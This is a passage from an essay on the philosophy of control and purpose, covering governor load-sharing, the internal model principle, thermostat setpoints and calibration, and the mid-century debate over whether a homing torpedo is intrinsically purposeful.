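No frequency f makes both rates zero. If the frequency settles, it settles at 60.01 Hz, where the two rates cancel and the total output is steady. The first generator then sheds 0.1 MW per second, or 6 MW a minute, and the other picks it up until one of them reaches a limit. If the first generator runs out of load to shed, the second controls the frequency, which rises to 60.02 Hz. If the second generator reaches full power before that happens, the frequency falls to 60.00 Hz.

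Real machines may swing the load back and forth instead of passing it steadily one way, an effect Overbye calls hunting. In the forum thread *Isochronous governor "fighting"*, someone who has worked at power plants recalls watching this happen between identical units with identical settings, each carrying only a couple of megawatts. The swings grew until one or both units tripped. A difference in setpoints may not have been the cause. Even with equal setpoints, every division of the load between the two machines would be a steady state, so nothing would return the load to an even split after a disturbance, and delays in the engines could then cause the swings.

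In the simple model, however, the drift comes from the 0.02 Hz difference, which nobody chose and neither dial shows. An operator who assigned both machines a setpoint of 60 Hz would wrongly expect the division of the load to stay constant. This counts against the view that an observer imposes the setpoint.

This case is less awkward for the view that the setpoint comes from the designer. On that view both setpoints are 60 Hz, because that is what everyone intended, and the second governor is miscalibrated. A repairman would talk this way, and reasonably so. But to explain the drift, we also need the frequency that each governor would actually hold on its own. We can predict where the load goes only from that frequency, whether or not we call it the "setpoint".

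The figure "60.02 Hz" summarises the springs or voltages inside the governors, which one might argue are the only real causes, but it captures what matters to the drift. If the owner replaced the second governor with one of a different design that responded at the same rate and would also hold 60.02 Hz alone, the load would still move at 6 MW a minute. If the replacement would hold 60.00 Hz alone, the drift would stop. Neither machine runs at its own resting frequency during the drift, so the explanation relies on what each would do by itself, a disposition that the frequency meter doesn't display.

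None of this makes the drift bad for the generators. The operators want each machine to carry load in proportion to its size, and they usually get this by giving the governors some droop, which makes them what Maxwell called moderators rather than governors. In one of Overbye's examples, two generators with 5% droop share the load of a third that has failed, and the frequency settles at 59.66 Hz until a slower, network-wide control brings it back.

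### Does exact regulation require an integrator?

Under certain conditions, integral control is the only way to hold a quantity exactly, according to a family of theorems called the internal model principle. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states the principle as two claims. The first is that a controller that uses error feedback and regulates perfectly contains an internal model of whatever produces the outside signals. The second is that if perfect regulation survives small changes in the system's parameters, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model.

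The integrator is a "model" of a constant load only in the sense that, when its input is zero, it keeps whatever value it has reached, as a constant load does. In Maxwell's equations, the resting position of the brake satisfies Gz = P − R, so the position matches the surplus of driving power that the governor has to cancel. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, point out that this sort of model needs no calibration, whereas exact regulation against a varying signal needs an internal generator that reproduces the signal exactly. If the load rises and falls once a second, for example, the controller must contain something that oscillates once a second. Although the model of a constant load needs no calibration, the resting speed still depends on the sensor, as the engine at 54.5 rpm illustrates.

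Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known version in the mid-1970s. It covers linear systems that somebody has already divided into a controller and a "plant", the thing it controls. It also assumes that regulation stays exact under any small change to the plant, but doesn't assume this for changes to the controller. Sontag notes in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) that some such condition is necessary, because a device whose output is always zero regulates perfectly but contains no model of anything.

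Sontag's own theorem does not require the division into plant and controller or the robustness. It assumes that sudden changes in the outside signal show up in the output before the system cancels them, and that the signals come from a source that keeps returning close to its earlier states, as the source of a constant signal does. It also assumes two technical conditions that linear systems always meet. Under these assumptions, some change of coordinates splits the system into two subsystems, one of which receives only the regulated output and can generate every signal in the class. For constant signals, this subsystem is typically an integrator.

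His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards food by sensing changes in the concentration of chemicals. When the concentration jumps, the activity of its receptors changes and then returns to its old level, even though the chemical is still there. Biologists call this adaptation. In the model that Sontag uses, x₁ is the concentration of receptors without the chemical bound to them, x₂ is the concentration of receptors with it, and L is the concentration of the chemical:

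x₁′ = a₁ − a₂x₁ + a₃x₂ − a₄x₁L

x₂′ = a₅ − a₆x₂ + a₄x₁L

Neither equation looks like an integrator. But if one adds them, L drops out:

(x₁ + x₂)′ = (a₁ + a₅) − [a₂x₁ + (a₆ − a₃)x₂].

The expression in square brackets is proportional to the receptors' activity. So the total concentration of receptors changes at a rate equal to a constant minus the activity, which again has the form c − K × y. The concentration can be steady only when the activity equals a₁ + a₅. This reference value is the sum of two constant rates, and no molecule in the model stores it or compares anything with it.

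Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, had already found integral control in an earlier model of the same bacterium. Experiments had shown that the bacterium adapts precisely even after dramatic changes in the amounts of the proteins involved, and Yi and colleagues argued that such robustness requires some form of integral control.

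These theorems assume exact regulation, which may be rare outside mathematics. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells and that near-perfect adaptation may serve them well enough. With a slightly leaky integrator, the difference can be small. If the earlier controller obeys du/dt = 30 − 0.5y − 0.001u, the engine settles at 60 rpm when u is near zero and at 59.8 rpm when u is 100. Strictly, this controller is a moderator, and its reference value is uncertain by 0.2 rpm unless the load is specified. Under Watt's governor, the engine's steady speed varied by nearly 8 rpm.

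### What a change of coordinates leaves to the observer

A change of coordinates redescribes a system without altering it. For example, one can describe the receptors by their total and their activity instead of by x₁ and x₂. Sontag's definition requires only that suitable coordinates exist, so one can't tell from the theorem which part of the system is the integrator, or whether any single part is. In Jenkin's governor one can point to the loose wheel, but in the bacterium the integrator is a sum over two kinds of receptor, which wouldn't appear in a list of individual molecules. The observer also chooses which quantity to call the output and where to put its zero. Sontag calls the use of zero as the target value a matter of convention.

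No choice of coordinates turns Watt's governor into an integral controller of the engine's speed. If some quantity in the engine changed at a rate equal to the speed minus a fixed value, the engine could run steadily only at that value. But its steady speed varies with the load, so there is no such quantity, however one describes the engine. Whether a system has an integrator is therefore a fact about the system, although which part counts as the integrator may not be.

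Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, leave more to the observer. They treat a model as a map from a larger system onto a simpler one that preserves how the states change, and they place this map outside both systems, in a designer's or theorist's descriptions of them. Their first three assumptions are that the whole system divides into environment, plant and controller, that it eventually enters a set of target states and stays there, and that the controller then runs without further influence from the plant. Together these imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. To reach the traditional conclusion that the controller models the environment, they need a fourth assumption, that each state of the environment eventually goes with exactly one state of the whole. They find this one hard to motivate.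 The third assumption is also strong, since a controller that has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin violates it.

The set of target states is given as part of the problem, not derived from the theorem. A governor that makes an engine settle at 60 rpm solves both the problem whose target is exactly 60 and the problem whose target is anything between 50 and 70. So the mathematics can't establish that 60 rpm is the speed the governor is supposed to reach. But varying the load with a brake on the flywheel and measuring the speed with a tachometer can establish that the engine returns to 60 rpm, rather than 50 or 70, under every load.

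## The room thermostat and its calibration

Jenkin's governor has no scale, so there is no marked speed to compare with the speed it holds. A room thermostat has a dial marked in degrees, and anyone with a thermometer can check whether the room is at the temperature set on the dial. When it isn't, several temperatures could be called the setpoint, and the thermostat's mechanism helps to tell them apart.

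### Strip, contacts and dial

A mechanical thermostat usually senses temperature with a bimetal, two strips of different metals bonded face to face. UCSB's *Bimetallic strip*, a physics demonstration page, states that when the temperature rises by ΔT, a metal strip of length L₀ grows by αL₀ΔT, where α is the metal's coefficient of expansion. The coefficient is 18 to 19 millionths per degree for brass and about 11 to 12.5 for steel, so the brass side grows more and the strip bends towards the steel. In a strip 10 cm long and 0.4 mm thick, one degree of warming lengthens the brass by less than a thousandth of a millimetre more than the steel, but it moves the free end by about a tenth of a millimetre.

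Stanley Mitick's 1960 patent for General Electric, *Thermostatic switch*, shows how such a strip can run a furnace. A supporting arm holds one end of the strip. The other end carries an electrical contact that moves between two fixed contacts, one for heating and one for cooling. As the room cools, the strip bends until its contact meets the heating contact, completing a 24-volt circuit that opens the furnace's gas valve. Turning the dial moves a cam that tilts the arm and strip, which changes how cold the strip must get before the contacts meet. A screw between the arm and the cam has the same effect, but the factory sets it, and the householder adjusts only the dial. A separate bimetal coil in the cover moves the pointer that shows the room temperature and does not affect the switching.

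An engineer could take this thermostat off the wall, put it in a box, slowly cool and warm the air, and note when it clicks. It would click at the same strip temperatures even with no furnace attached. Watt's governor has no settling speed away from its engine, so in this respect the thermostat contains more of its reference value than the governor does.

### The gap between on and off

A magnet near the free end of the strip tends to hold it in its current contact position. As the room cools, the strip pulls harder against the magnet until it breaks free and snaps across to the heating contact. As the room warms, the strip has to overcome the magnet again to return, so the contacts close at one temperature and open at a higher one. The quick movement also limits arcing, the sparking that occurs when contacts part slowly.

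Suppose the contacts close at 21.5 °C and open at 22.5 °C. At 22 °C the furnace may be on or off, depending on which of those two temperatures the room reached last. In *Reflections on Cybernetics*, the philosopher and cybernetician Ernst von Glasersfeld (2000) explains why a designer would want this gap. A very sensitive thermostat with a single switching point would start the heater a fraction of a degree below that point and the cooler a fraction above it, alternating between them for ever.

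People disagree about which temperature in the gap to call the setpoint. McMaster-Carr's *Snap-Action Thermostats*, a page in an industrial supplier's catalogue, defines it as the temperature at which the switch trips as the room or machine heats up, so a thermostat set at 100 °F with a differential of 20 °F resets at 80 °F. By that convention, the thermostat in the example has a setpoint of 22.5 °C and a differential of 1 °C. Other people would call the middle of the gap, 22 °C, the setpoint. They all expect the switch to click at the same temperatures, so they disagree only about the word, much as the two mill owners disagreed only about which load to treat as normal.

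The room's temperature can also differ from the strip's. A house keeps warming after the furnace stops, so Mitick's thermostat contains a small resistor that heats the strip while the furnace runs and opens the contacts early. Suppose this resistor would keep the strip 2° warmer than the room if the furnace never stopped. The strip is then on average 0.5° warmer than the room when the furnace runs a quarter of the time, and 1.5° warmer when colder weather makes it run three quarters of the time. The strip still switches at the same temperatures, so the room averages 1° cooler in the colder weather. Mitick mentions this lower control point on cold days as a reason to heat the strip only slightly. Engineers call the effect droop, the same term they use when a governor's speed falls under a heavy load.

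### A contact position but no graded error

While the contacts are apart, the space between them varies with temperature. If we ignore the magnet, its width is roughly

x = c(T − S),

where T is the temperature of the strip, c is the distance the free end moves per degree, and S is the temperature at which the contacts would just touch. This is a difference between a sensed value and a fixed one, although no separate component does the subtracting. Unlike the balancing speed in Watt's governor, S stays the same until somebody turns the dial or the screw.

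The width x is nevertheless not an error signal, because the furnace doesn't respond to its size. The furnace responds to the current, which is the same whether the room is at 15 °C or 21 °C. In the trade magazine article *A thermostat is just a switch*, Fey compares the thermostat's two heating terminals to those of a light switch. Such a switch can signal that the room is too cold, but not by how much.

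The limitation comes from the switch, not the bimetal. Penn State's *Bimetallic Thermostat Controls* describes a thermostat in which a bimetal, cam, spring and diaphragm change the pressure of compressed air, and the pressure moves valves and dampers. Because air pressure can take intermediate values, this type of thermostat can have a graded error signal.

In *Cybernetics, Experience, and the Concept of Self* (1979), von Glasersfeld lists the essential parts of a thermostat as a sense organ, a reference value, a comparator and an error signal. A digital thermostat fits this list better than Mitick's. Its sensor is typically a component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature, and a chip converts the resistance into a number. Suppose the memory holds 20.0 and the sensor reading is 19.3. The program subtracts the second from the first, gets 0.7, and switches on the furnace if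 the result is more than, say, 0.5. One could open this thermostat and find both the reference value and the error in it.

Even a digital thermostat usually doesn't pass its graded error on to the furnace. Haidekker (2014) points out in *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* that connecting the power wire to the furnace wire is enough to start the furnace. The digital thermostat connects the same two wires as the bimetal one, and the 0.7 has no further effect unless the program also uses it for something else, such as deciding how long to keep the wires connected.

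A stored number doesn't guarantee that the room will match it. If the memory holds 20 and the sensor reads two degrees low, the computed error is zero when the room is at 22.

### One thermostat and five temperatures

Suppose a woman moves into a house with a bimetal thermostat and wants the living room at 21 °C. The thermostat in her last home kept rooms a degree warmer than its dial setting, so she sets this one to 20. But this one keeps the room two degrees warmer. Its contacts close at 21.5 and open at 22.5, and the room averages about 22.

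Someone could repaint the scale so that the dial's current position reads 22, or turn the adjusting screw until the contacts open and close two degrees lower.

| Candidate for the setpoint (°C) | At first | Scale repainted | Screw turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the dial | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Contacts close | 21.5 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| Contacts open | 22.5 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Average room temperature | 22 | 22 | 20 |
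| Temperature the occupant wants | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Repainting the dial changes only the number it shows. Turning the calibration screw changes both switching temperatures, and so the room's temperature, but not the number on the dial. Neither changes the 21 degrees the occupant wants, because that target isn't among the thermostat's parts, which are a cam, a screw, a strip and some paint.

The average of 22 isn't strictly a property of the thermostat either, since it also depends on the house and furnace. If the room warms and cools at steady rates between 21.5 and 22.5, the average is 22 whether the furnace runs for ten minutes in the hour or for fifty. If the radiators stay hot after the furnace stops, the room might peak at 22.9 and fall to 21.4, and the average would be a little over 22.1. The switching temperatures are the better candidate for a setpoint that belongs to the device, although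 there are two of them.

Ordinary definitions don't separate these temperatures because they normally coincide. *Thermostats & Setpoints*, UC Davis' guide for people in its buildings, defines a set point as the temperature at which a thermostat has been set. InspectAPedia, a home inspection website, describes the set temperature as the one the occupant is requesting. But the woman in the example is asking for 21 by turning a dial to 20. Once she learns how this thermostat behaves, she will turn the dial to 19, which is further from the temperature she wants but will bring the room to it.

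### Two meanings of "error"

Before anyone has adjusted the scale or the screw, the same room is at 21.3 °C and cooling, the contacts have closed, and the furnace is running. If "error" means the difference that drives the heater, the error is that the strip is too cold. But the room is already 1.3° too warm by the dial and 0.3° too warm for the occupant, which is an error in the sense of a fault. The heater is therefore making the room worse by her standard while reducing the difference the thermostat responds to.

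Even a thermostat in perfect order needs the kind of error that drives the contacts, which would never move if the room never departed from the middle of the gap. A calibration fault can persist for years without driving anything. The loop can't remove the two-degree disagreement between dial and room because no part of the loop responds to it. The strip responds to its own temperature, not to the numbers on the dial.

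The driving difference is observer-relative only in minor ways, such as the choice of which temperature in the gap to measure it from. The fault depends on which standard is chosen, such as the printed scale or the occupant's comfort. Once somebody has chosen a standard, such as the 21 degrees the occupant likes, the size of the fault has to be measured rather than decided.

### Calibration against an outside thermometer

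To calibrate the thermostat, a repairman hangs a good thermometer beside it, waits for the two to reach the same temperature, and turns the dial slowly until the contacts click. If they click with the thermometer at 22 and the dial at 20, he can turn the calibration screw. If the thermostat switches on and off at different temperatures, he would turn the dial both ways and take the middle. Some older thermostats can be calibrated without a screw. Their strip tips a glass bulb in which a drop of mercury closes the circuit, so the angle at which the thermostat hangs affects when it switches. InspectAPedia's *Thermostat Calibration* describes tilting the whole backing plate on the wall to shift the operating range.

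The thermometer has to be separate from the thermostat. Mitick's thermostat has a thermometer in its cover, but if its coil also reads two degrees low, it will show 20 when the room is at 22. The dial and pointer will then agree, and the occupant's only sign of trouble will be that she feels warm.

The repairman could instead move the scale by repainting it. Either way, the dial and the room agree afterwards, so calibration alone gives no reason to prefer one adjustment to the other. The household can tell the difference, because turning the screw cools the house by two degrees and repainting doesn't. Neither adjustment gives the occupant the temperature she wants. If she leaves the dial where it is, repainting keeps the room a degree too warm for her, and turning the screw makes it a degree too cold. UC Davis similarly warns its staff and students that a room at its set point isn't always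 comfortable.

Was the thermostat mistaken before the repair, or merely different from others? Suppose the maker had printed only "cooler" and "warmer" at the ends of the dial. The strip would bend in the same way and the contacts would close at the same 21.5 °C, but there would be nothing for the thermostat to get wrong. Many radiator valves have scales from 1 to 5, and it would be odd to call such a valve mistaken because 3 gives 22 °C instead of 21. So the strip and the contacts can't be mistaken by themselves. The mistake requires a scale in degrees, by which the maker tells the buyer what to expect from each position. (Whether the thermostat also believes something false about the room is a further question.)

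The mistake in the scale doesn't depend on who is looking at it. The scale gets its meaning from a public convention and from the maker's use of it, much as the arms of Watt's governor, on Bechtel's account, got their function from its design. A visitor who decides that "20" on this dial means 22 doesn't correct the mistake, and the next buyer will still get a warmer room than the scale led her to expect.

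### Bateson's alternating levels

When the occupant feels warm, she can respond to the one-degree difference by turning the dial, waiting, and perhaps turning it again. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson builds a theory on this observation in *Mind and Nature* (1979).

Bateson borrows the biologist Horst Mittelstaedt's distinction between two ways of improving an action. A man with a rifle sees through the sights that his aim is off and corrects it before he fires, which Mittelstaedt called feedback. A man who shoots at a flying bird with a shotgun has no time to correct his aim. He can improve only over many shots, through practice that changes how his nerves and muscles will respond next time. Mittelstaedt called this calibration. Calibration in this sense means acquiring a setting, without using an outside thermometer or printed scale.

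According to Bateson, feedback and calibration alternate in a house. The changing temperature acts on the thermostat, whose switch is a calibration because it has fixed thresholds. The knob setting is another calibration, which he calls the bias, and it determines the temperature around which the house oscillates. If the house has averaged 65 °F, its owner may say that it has been too cold lately and turn the knob. The bias is therefore also controlled by feedback, with the sense organ in the owner's skin. The owner's own threshold can change too, after years in the tropics or after deliberate outdoor training, which he might take up because he has become a monk or a soldier.

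At 65 °F the thermostat is doing exactly what its setting makes it do, and the strip has no departure to correct. In the wider loop that includes the owner, 65 is a departure, and he turns the knob in response. So an error in the sense of a fault by somebody's standard can also be an error signal that drives correction in a larger loop containing that person. The repairman forms another such loop when he measures the mismatch between dial and room with his thermometer and adjusts the thermostat with a screwdriver. But if nobody lives in the house and no repairman comes, no loop responds to the mismatch.

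Bateson asks whether the alternation belongs to the house or is an artifact of his description. He answers that the owner judges from a sample of recent experience, which takes time to accumulate, so the resetting has to come in separate steps. But he adds that samples are also artifacts of description and would not exist in a world of purely physical causes, which makes his answer less firm than it first appears.

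In the thermostat itself, setting and switching are easier to tell apart than Bateson suggests. Changes in room temperature bend the strip but don't turn the dial, and turning the dial tilts the arm whatever the temperature is. Setting and switching involve different parts, and one can move either part while holding the other still. Bateson's doubts have more force when applied to the owner. An owner who adjusts the dial every few minutes according to how he feels is hardly judging from a sample, and it becomes unclear whether he is resetting a controller or has become part of one.

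### A purpose for the device and a purpose in it

In 1969 the cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished a purpose that someone has for a system from a purpose of the system itself. Von Glasersfeld applied this distinction to thermostats twice, in slightly different ways. In 1979 he treated keeping the temperature near the reference value as the thermostat's own purpose, and said that an outside agent sets that value as a purpose for the thermostat. In 2000 he treated maintaining the desired temperature as the user's purpose for the thermostat, and said that the purpose in the device was only to eliminate a difference.

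In the later, more careful version, von Glasersfeld remarks that the thermostat knows nothing about rooms or desirable temperatures. This version also explains how a miscalibrated thermostat can both work and fail. The purpose for the thermostat is to keep the room at 21 degrees, which it misses by one degree. It still achieves whatever purpose there is in the device, because its contacts close and open as the strip's temperature requires.

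"Eliminate a difference" describes the digital thermostat more exactly than the bimetal one. Mitick's bimetal thermostat has no second number to compare the temperature with, and between 21.5 and 22.5 it leaves the switch as it was. Von Glasersfeld himself says that a good thermostat needs an area of inaction around its reference value. It would be fairer to say that the bimetal device starts the heater at one temperature and stops it at another, which keeps the room between them. It is less clear whether this deserves the word "purpose", since the description is complete without it.

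The distinction also doesn't separate what is in the device from what people put there. Von Glasersfeld says that the thermostat is designed to remove the discrepancy, and in the earlier chapter he calls such devices obviously the result of deliberate design. So the purpose in the device also came from someone, just as the statue's weight came from the sculptor. That purpose is internal because one can discover it by examining the thermostat, whereas one has to ask the occupant to discover the purpose for the thermostat.

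### Which part controls which?

Ranulph Glanville was a cybernetician who wanted his field to take account of the observer. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out*, Glanville (1982) argues that whether the thermostat or the heating counts as the controller "depends on a point of view". He grants that the thermostat traditionally controls the heating, but points out that the temperature around the thermostat makes it switch. Because the heating partly produces that temperature, it at least partly controls the thermostat.

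Glanville is right that the causation is circular, as it is in every feedback loop. He is also right, in his later survey *Second Order Cybernetics*, that the stability lies between the parts. Neither the furnace nor the thermostat can keep the house at 22 °C alone, and a furnace without a switch would overheat it.

The usual objection is that a weak signal switches a strong source of power. Crawford (2022) explains in his newsletter that a thermostat merely connects a 24-volt supply to the coils of relays, which turn the equipment on and off. At 0.4 amps, such a circuit uses about 10 watts, while the furnace it starts may deliver 20,000. Some industrial thermostats carry the full line voltage through their contacts, but bending the strip still takes very little energy. The return path from the furnace to the thermostat has no such amplification, since the furnace heats the whole house and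 only a minute fraction of that heat reaches the strip. Anyone with the right meters would find this asymmetry, whatever their point of view.

Glanville knew of the objection, and says that calling the low-energy part the controller is a habit from the physics of energy that is no longer compelling once one looks at organisation and the passing of messages. He has a point, because a large difference in power isn't enough for control. A dropped match can burn down a barn, releasing far more energy than it had, but it doesn't control the fire. The power ratio shows the direction in which the loop amplifies, but it doesn't by itself show that a part is a controller.

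Altering the parts and observing the effects gives better evidence. Suppose the house loses 8 kilowatts when it is 22 °C inside and 0 °C outside. A 20-kilowatt furnace then runs 40% of the time. If the owner replaces it with a 16-kilowatt furnace, it runs 50% of the time and the room still averages about 22 °C. If he instead turns the dial down by two degrees, the room drops to 20 °C. Within wide limits, then, the thermostat's setting determines the room temperature regardless of the furnace's size.

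A feedback controller opposes the departures of some quantity from a particular value, and in this house the quantity is the temperature. If the temperature outside falls to −10 °C, the house loses about 11.6 kilowatts, and the 20-kilowatt furnace has to run 58% of the time instead of 40%, while the room stays near 22 °C. Nothing holds the fraction of time that the contacts stay closed steady, so the description can't be reversed to say that the furnace controls that fraction.

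Glanville could reply that this definition of a controller is itself a point of view, and in a sense it is. If "controls" only means "has an effect on", then the furnace does control the thermostat. But people using either definition would make the same prediction about the room temperature after a change of furnace. An observer also has to decide whether the gas valve is part of the controller or the furnace, but that decision doesn't change the temperature at which the valve opens.

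## The homing torpedo and the dispute over built-in purpose

A thermostat's setting and the occupant's wish are both temperatures, so one can compare them in degrees. A homing torpedo has no such common scale, because the people who launch it want it to hit a ship, while its steering gear responds to something else, such as the direction of a noise. Yet *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) uses the torpedo as its example of an "intrinsically purposeful" machine.

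Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Wiener a mathematician and Bigelow an engineer. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to a device that Wiener and Bigelow tried to build during the war to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

### Purpose defined by behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to classify behaviour without looking inside the object, so they considered only the outside events that affect it, the changes it produces in its surroundings, and the relations between the two. They call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

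The torpedo's final condition is contact with the ship. A clock is built for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it has no final condition, because its hands don't move toward any particular position. A gun has none either, since it works the same way whether a soldier aims it or fires at random. Being made or used for a purpose therefore doesn't make a machine purposeful on this definition, and this is the sense in which the torpedo's purpose is supposed to be intrinsic.

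This sense is weaker than "whatever anyone thinks of it" because the definition includes the words "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the definition is vague, but they defend the concept of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. They say that someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the purpose, not which muscles to contract, and they call this purpose a physiological fact. But a physiological fact concerns the inside of the body, which their method leaves out.

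"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses feedback to make its definition more precise. It calls purposeful behaviour teleological when the behaviour is controlled by its error, the difference between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose". The paper describes purposefulness as independent of causality and recommends studying purpose without raising causal questions. It therefore claims less than it is often credited with, which is explaining purpose by present causes that act in a loop.

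"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" gives an example that is hard to reconcile with its definition of a goal as the final condition that an object reaches. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, swing back too far, and keep swinging more widely until it misses. The paper compares it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as he brings a glass to his mouth, until the water spills. It describes both as failing. But the machine never reaches a final condition, and its track alone gives no reason to say that the light was its goal. To call the miss a failure, an observer has to know the goal from another source, perhaps other runs or the machine's wiring.

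### What the torpedo holds steady

Suppose a simple torpedo has a microphone on each side of its nose, and its rudder turns it toward the side where a ship's propellers sound louder. The controlled variable is the bearing of the noise, the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the source. The reference value is zero, and the error signal is the difference in loudness. No part of this circuit responds to the ship's distance, so the value the torpedo holds is not contact, the final condition in the 1943 definition.

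Keeping the bearing error at zero is neither necessary nor sufficient for the torpedo to hit a ship. If one microphone is slightly less sensitive than the other, the torpedo may settle with the noise 5° to one side of its nose. It then approaches a stationary ship 1,000 metres away along a spiral about 1,004 metres long. A real torpedo can't turn tightly enough to complete the last few metres of the spiral, but it still hits the ship because the hull is wide. A perfectly adjusted torpedo that chases a faster ship keeps its bearing error at zero but never reaches the ship.

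Torpedoes with the same goal can also have different reference values. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a cat runs towards where the mouse will be, not where it is. If a ship crosses the line of sight at right angles at 15 knots, a torpedo travelling at 30 knots should hold the noise 30° off its nose to intercept the ship, whereas the simple torpedo holds it at zero. An engineer who found either value in the steering gear would have found a setpoint, but would need to know about the sea, the speeds and the explosive charge to work out that the torpedo is for sinking ships.

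### The exchange of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition in a paper in the October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science. A reply from two of the original authors and then Taylor's rejoinder immediately follow it in the same issue.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objects that the definition never explains "correlation". In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and whatever comes to rest stands in some relation to something. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, recounts two of Taylor's examples. A roulette wheel with a weight fixed to its rim comes to rest in a definite position, so under the definition, adding the weight would make the wheel purposeful. Similarly, a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve would have had a goal, because its hands would have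 reached a final condition in definite correlation with an event.

The breakdown becomes a goal only because somebody picks it as the end state. One could equally pick the moment the clock struck nine. In his rejoinder, Taylor cites C. A. Mace's 1935 argument that one can plausibly select any state that results as the end of the process.

Feedback doesn't remove the difficulty, because one can describe it without referring to a goal. In a footnote, Taylor restates negative feedback as what happens when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it and oppose whatever it is doing. This description applies to the torpedo's rudder and makes no reference to a ship.

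Rosenblueth and Wiener reply to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. According to Nahas, they insist that purpose must be recognisable from the act, not from the structure of the thing that acts. Their example, which also appears in *The Things We Do*, is a car that follows a man. They ask whether the analysis changes if mechanical controls steer the car instead of a driver. If an observer can see that the car is pursuing the man, the observer has identified its purpose before finding out who or what is steering.

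The car does support them, because it would turn whenever the man turned, and a clock that stops at midnight does nothing comparable. But this support depends on what the car would do on other occasions, which a single track doesn't show. According to Nahas, the reply allows for passive purposeful behaviour, and counts the movements of a compass needle and of a weighted roulette wheel as examples. This keeps their position consistent by accepting Taylor's case of the wheel, but "purposeful" then covers a great many things that settle, and no longer distinguishes torpedoes from them.

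In his rejoinder, Taylor acknowledged that the reply had removed some difficulties and that he should have given his own account of purpose. He then defined behaviour as purposeful if the thing behaving desires some future state and believes that the behaviour will help bring it about. He allowed the belief to be tacit. If a man sits on a chair and it collapses, we say he believed it would hold him, even though he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also observed that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do.

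Taylor locates the man's purpose in the man's own desire, so it doesn't depend on which end state an onlooker selects. But this account settles the case of the torpedo only if we already know that torpedoes have no desires or tacit beliefs, and Taylor uses "belief" loosely enough to make that less obvious than it sounds.

### A target that isn't there

In "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties that became standard. One is that the target may not exist. If purposeful behaviour is behaviour directed to a correlation with another object, that object must exist. But people look for things that don't exist, and a crew can launch a torpedo at a ship that has already sunk.

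This difficulty had come up before the torpedo, in a 1918 passage by the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry that Nahas quotes. Perry described someone hunting for a pin, who isn't after any particular pin and can keep hunting even when there is none in the room. He suggested that finding a pin relates to the hunt as a hypothetical key relates to the lock it would fit. One can describe a lock by the key that would open it, even if that key doesn't exist.

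An internal reference value seems to give Perry's suggestion a mechanism. The torpedo's circuit is disposed to turn the rudder towards the louder side, and it has this disposition before launch and whether or not a ship is near. We could therefore say that the torpedo is directed to a condition, equal loudness on both sides, rather than to an object. This also explains why a ship can protect itself by towing a louder decoy, since the circuit responds to noise and turns the torpedo towards the decoy.

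The answer fails in a silent sea, where both microphones pick up nothing, the difference between them is zero, and the torpedo runs straight on. Its error signal is the same as when it is heading directly for a ship. If equal loudness is the goal, the torpedo has already attained it with no ship present. A designer could add a second circuit that makes the torpedo circle whenever the total loudness is too low, so that it would at least behave differently in silence than when heading for a ship.

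The torpedo would still have no way of being wrong about the decoy. As it approaches the decoy, its error signal falls to zero just as it would with a ship, and no quantity inside the torpedo indicates a mistake. The crew that launched it will say it missed. The miss is a fault by their standard, like the two-degree difference between the thermostat's dial and the room, and the control loop doesn't respond to it.

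### One track and several goals

Scheffler also objects that a single course of behaviour fits more than one goal. Suppose a torpedo strikes a ship at the stern and explodes. It has reached the ship, the propeller, the loudest source of noise in the area, and a certain latitude and longitude at ten past four. Each of these final conditions meets the 1943 definition, and the torpedo's track gives no reason to pick one as the goal over the others.

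The error signal helps more here, because it rules out the point on the map as the torpedo's goal. The rudder responds to a difference in loudness and to nothing that varies with latitude, so if the ship had been a mile further north, the torpedo would have gone north. Someone could establish this without opening the torpedo, by moving the noise and watching the rudder.

But several candidates for the torpedo's goal remain. The ship's propeller makes the noise, the noise moves the microphones, and the microphones produce two voltages that the circuit compares. In a normal attack, all of these change together. If an engineer disconnects the microphones and supplies equal voltages from a battery, the torpedo runs straight, so the goal that most closely matches the error signal is "equal voltages". That describes the steering accurately, but it is a strange goal for a torpedo. A torpedo steered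 only by battery voltages would never sink a ship, and nobody would have built it.

The circuit doesn't determine which item in this chain is the goal. The thermostat posed the same choice, since its strip responds to its own temperature while the occupant cares about the room's. One could decide by asking which item the designers meant the torpedo to reach, much as Bechtel relied on Watt's design work to say what the governor's arms represent. The goal would then depend on the designers, but the facts that rule out the latitude as the goal would not. An observer can choose either the propeller or its noise as the goal, but can't make it a map reference.

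### Nagel's independent variables

The 1950 reply left the torpedo in the same class as the compass needle. Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), tried to distinguish such things, building on Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). The test case is a marble in a bowl, which rolls back when pushed aside from any direction. It returns to the same state after a range of disturbances, but few people would say that the bottom of the bowl is its goal.

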